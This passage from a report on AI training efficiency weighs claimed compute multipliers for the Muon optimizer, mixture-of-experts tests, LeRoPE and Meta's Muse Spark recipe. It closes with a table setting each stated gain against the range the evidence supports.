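Muon's own calculations slightly reduce its benefit. Neither Wen and colleagues, who counted tokens, nor Qiu and colleagues, who left the optimizer's arithmetic out of their FLOP totals, accounted for this. NVIDIA measured training speed on its own chips and found that switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the rate of useful model calculations by 2% for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and 4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. That would reduce a multiplier of 1.4 to about 1.35. The slowdown can be larger with other setups. According to *Dion3* (2026), Muon's success on Kimi K2 depended on a favourable combination of model design, software and ways of dividing the work among chips.

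### A mixture-of-experts test and two claims from 2026

A 2025 paper, also called *Muon*, tested the optimizer on mixture-of-experts models. It reports that Muon reaches any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, a multiplier of 1.9 to 2.1. These figures come from loss curves during training. Wen and colleagues found that such curves can cross more than once as the learning rate falls toward the end of training, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may not have the lower loss at the end.

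Muon's final losses are also 2–4% lower than AdamW's at equal compute, but that gap is about the size of the tuning error that Qiu and colleagues warn about. The paper scales Muon's steps to match AdamW's so that both can use the same settings, but the best settings for one optimizer are often poor for another. The test supports a gain from Muon on this design, but not a precise factor of 2.

Multipliers for the mixture-of-experts design have a further problem, because they count FLOP but not the other resources that training needs, such as memory. Moonlight, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with Muon, has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. By the usual formula, training it on 5.7 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.5 × 10²³ for an ordinary model of the same size. But the chips still have to store all 16 billion parameters.

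Some innovations remain useful across scales. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common today. A claim based on small models is safer if the technique has likewise stayed in use as models grew.

Two 2026 claims discussed earlier show a trade-off between the size of a claimed gain and its certainty. Karypis and colleagues reported a compute multiplier of 1.034 for LeRoPE, their change to how models encode position. This gain is small but believable for that model and text, because they had to extend the baseline curve by only 3.4% in compute. The multiplier for a model a thousand times larger is unknown.

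Meta claims a compute multiplier of more than 10 for Muse Spark's recipe, but the baseline is Meta's own previous model, so part of the gain may come from catching up with better recipes elsewhere. The claim could still be correct, but it doesn't show a tenfold advance for the whole field. To check it, outsiders would need the compute and results of the small models, the measure of performance and the inference budget.

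### The claims side by side

The third column of the table gives the range or bound that the evidence supports for the models and tests in question.

| Claim | Stated N | Defensible range or bound | Deciding weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting (Davidson and colleagues) | > 9 on many benchmarks | 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets; probably more in mathematics | Undertrained baseline models |
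| Minerva with majority voting, on MATH (Davidson and colleagues) | 1,200,000 | > 67 against PaLM as Google trained it | Straight line extended far beyond the baseline |
| InstructGPT (Davidson and colleagues) | > 3,900 | > 130 on three benchmarks; no gain on many others | Two bounds multiplied, on a test that matched the training goal |
| Feedback on each step for verifiers (Davidson and colleagues) | 8 | 7 to 8 on one mathematics test | Uncertain compute of the larger model |
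| Reasoning training (Epoch AI) | About 10 | 1 to 100 with long thinking; about 3 for the training alone | 20 to 60 times as much output |
| Muon (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 1.1 to 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters | Sensitivity to how well each optimizer is tuned |
| Muon on mixture-of-experts models (*Muon*) | 1.9 to 2.1 | > 1 if the AdamW baseline was well tuned | Losses compared before training had finished |
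| LeRoPE (Karypis and colleagues) | 1.034 | About 1.03 at 2.5 billion parameters | No test at larger scale |
| Muse Spark's recipe (Meta) | > 10 | > 10 over Meta's previous recipe, if the fitted curve holds | Baseline from a single company |
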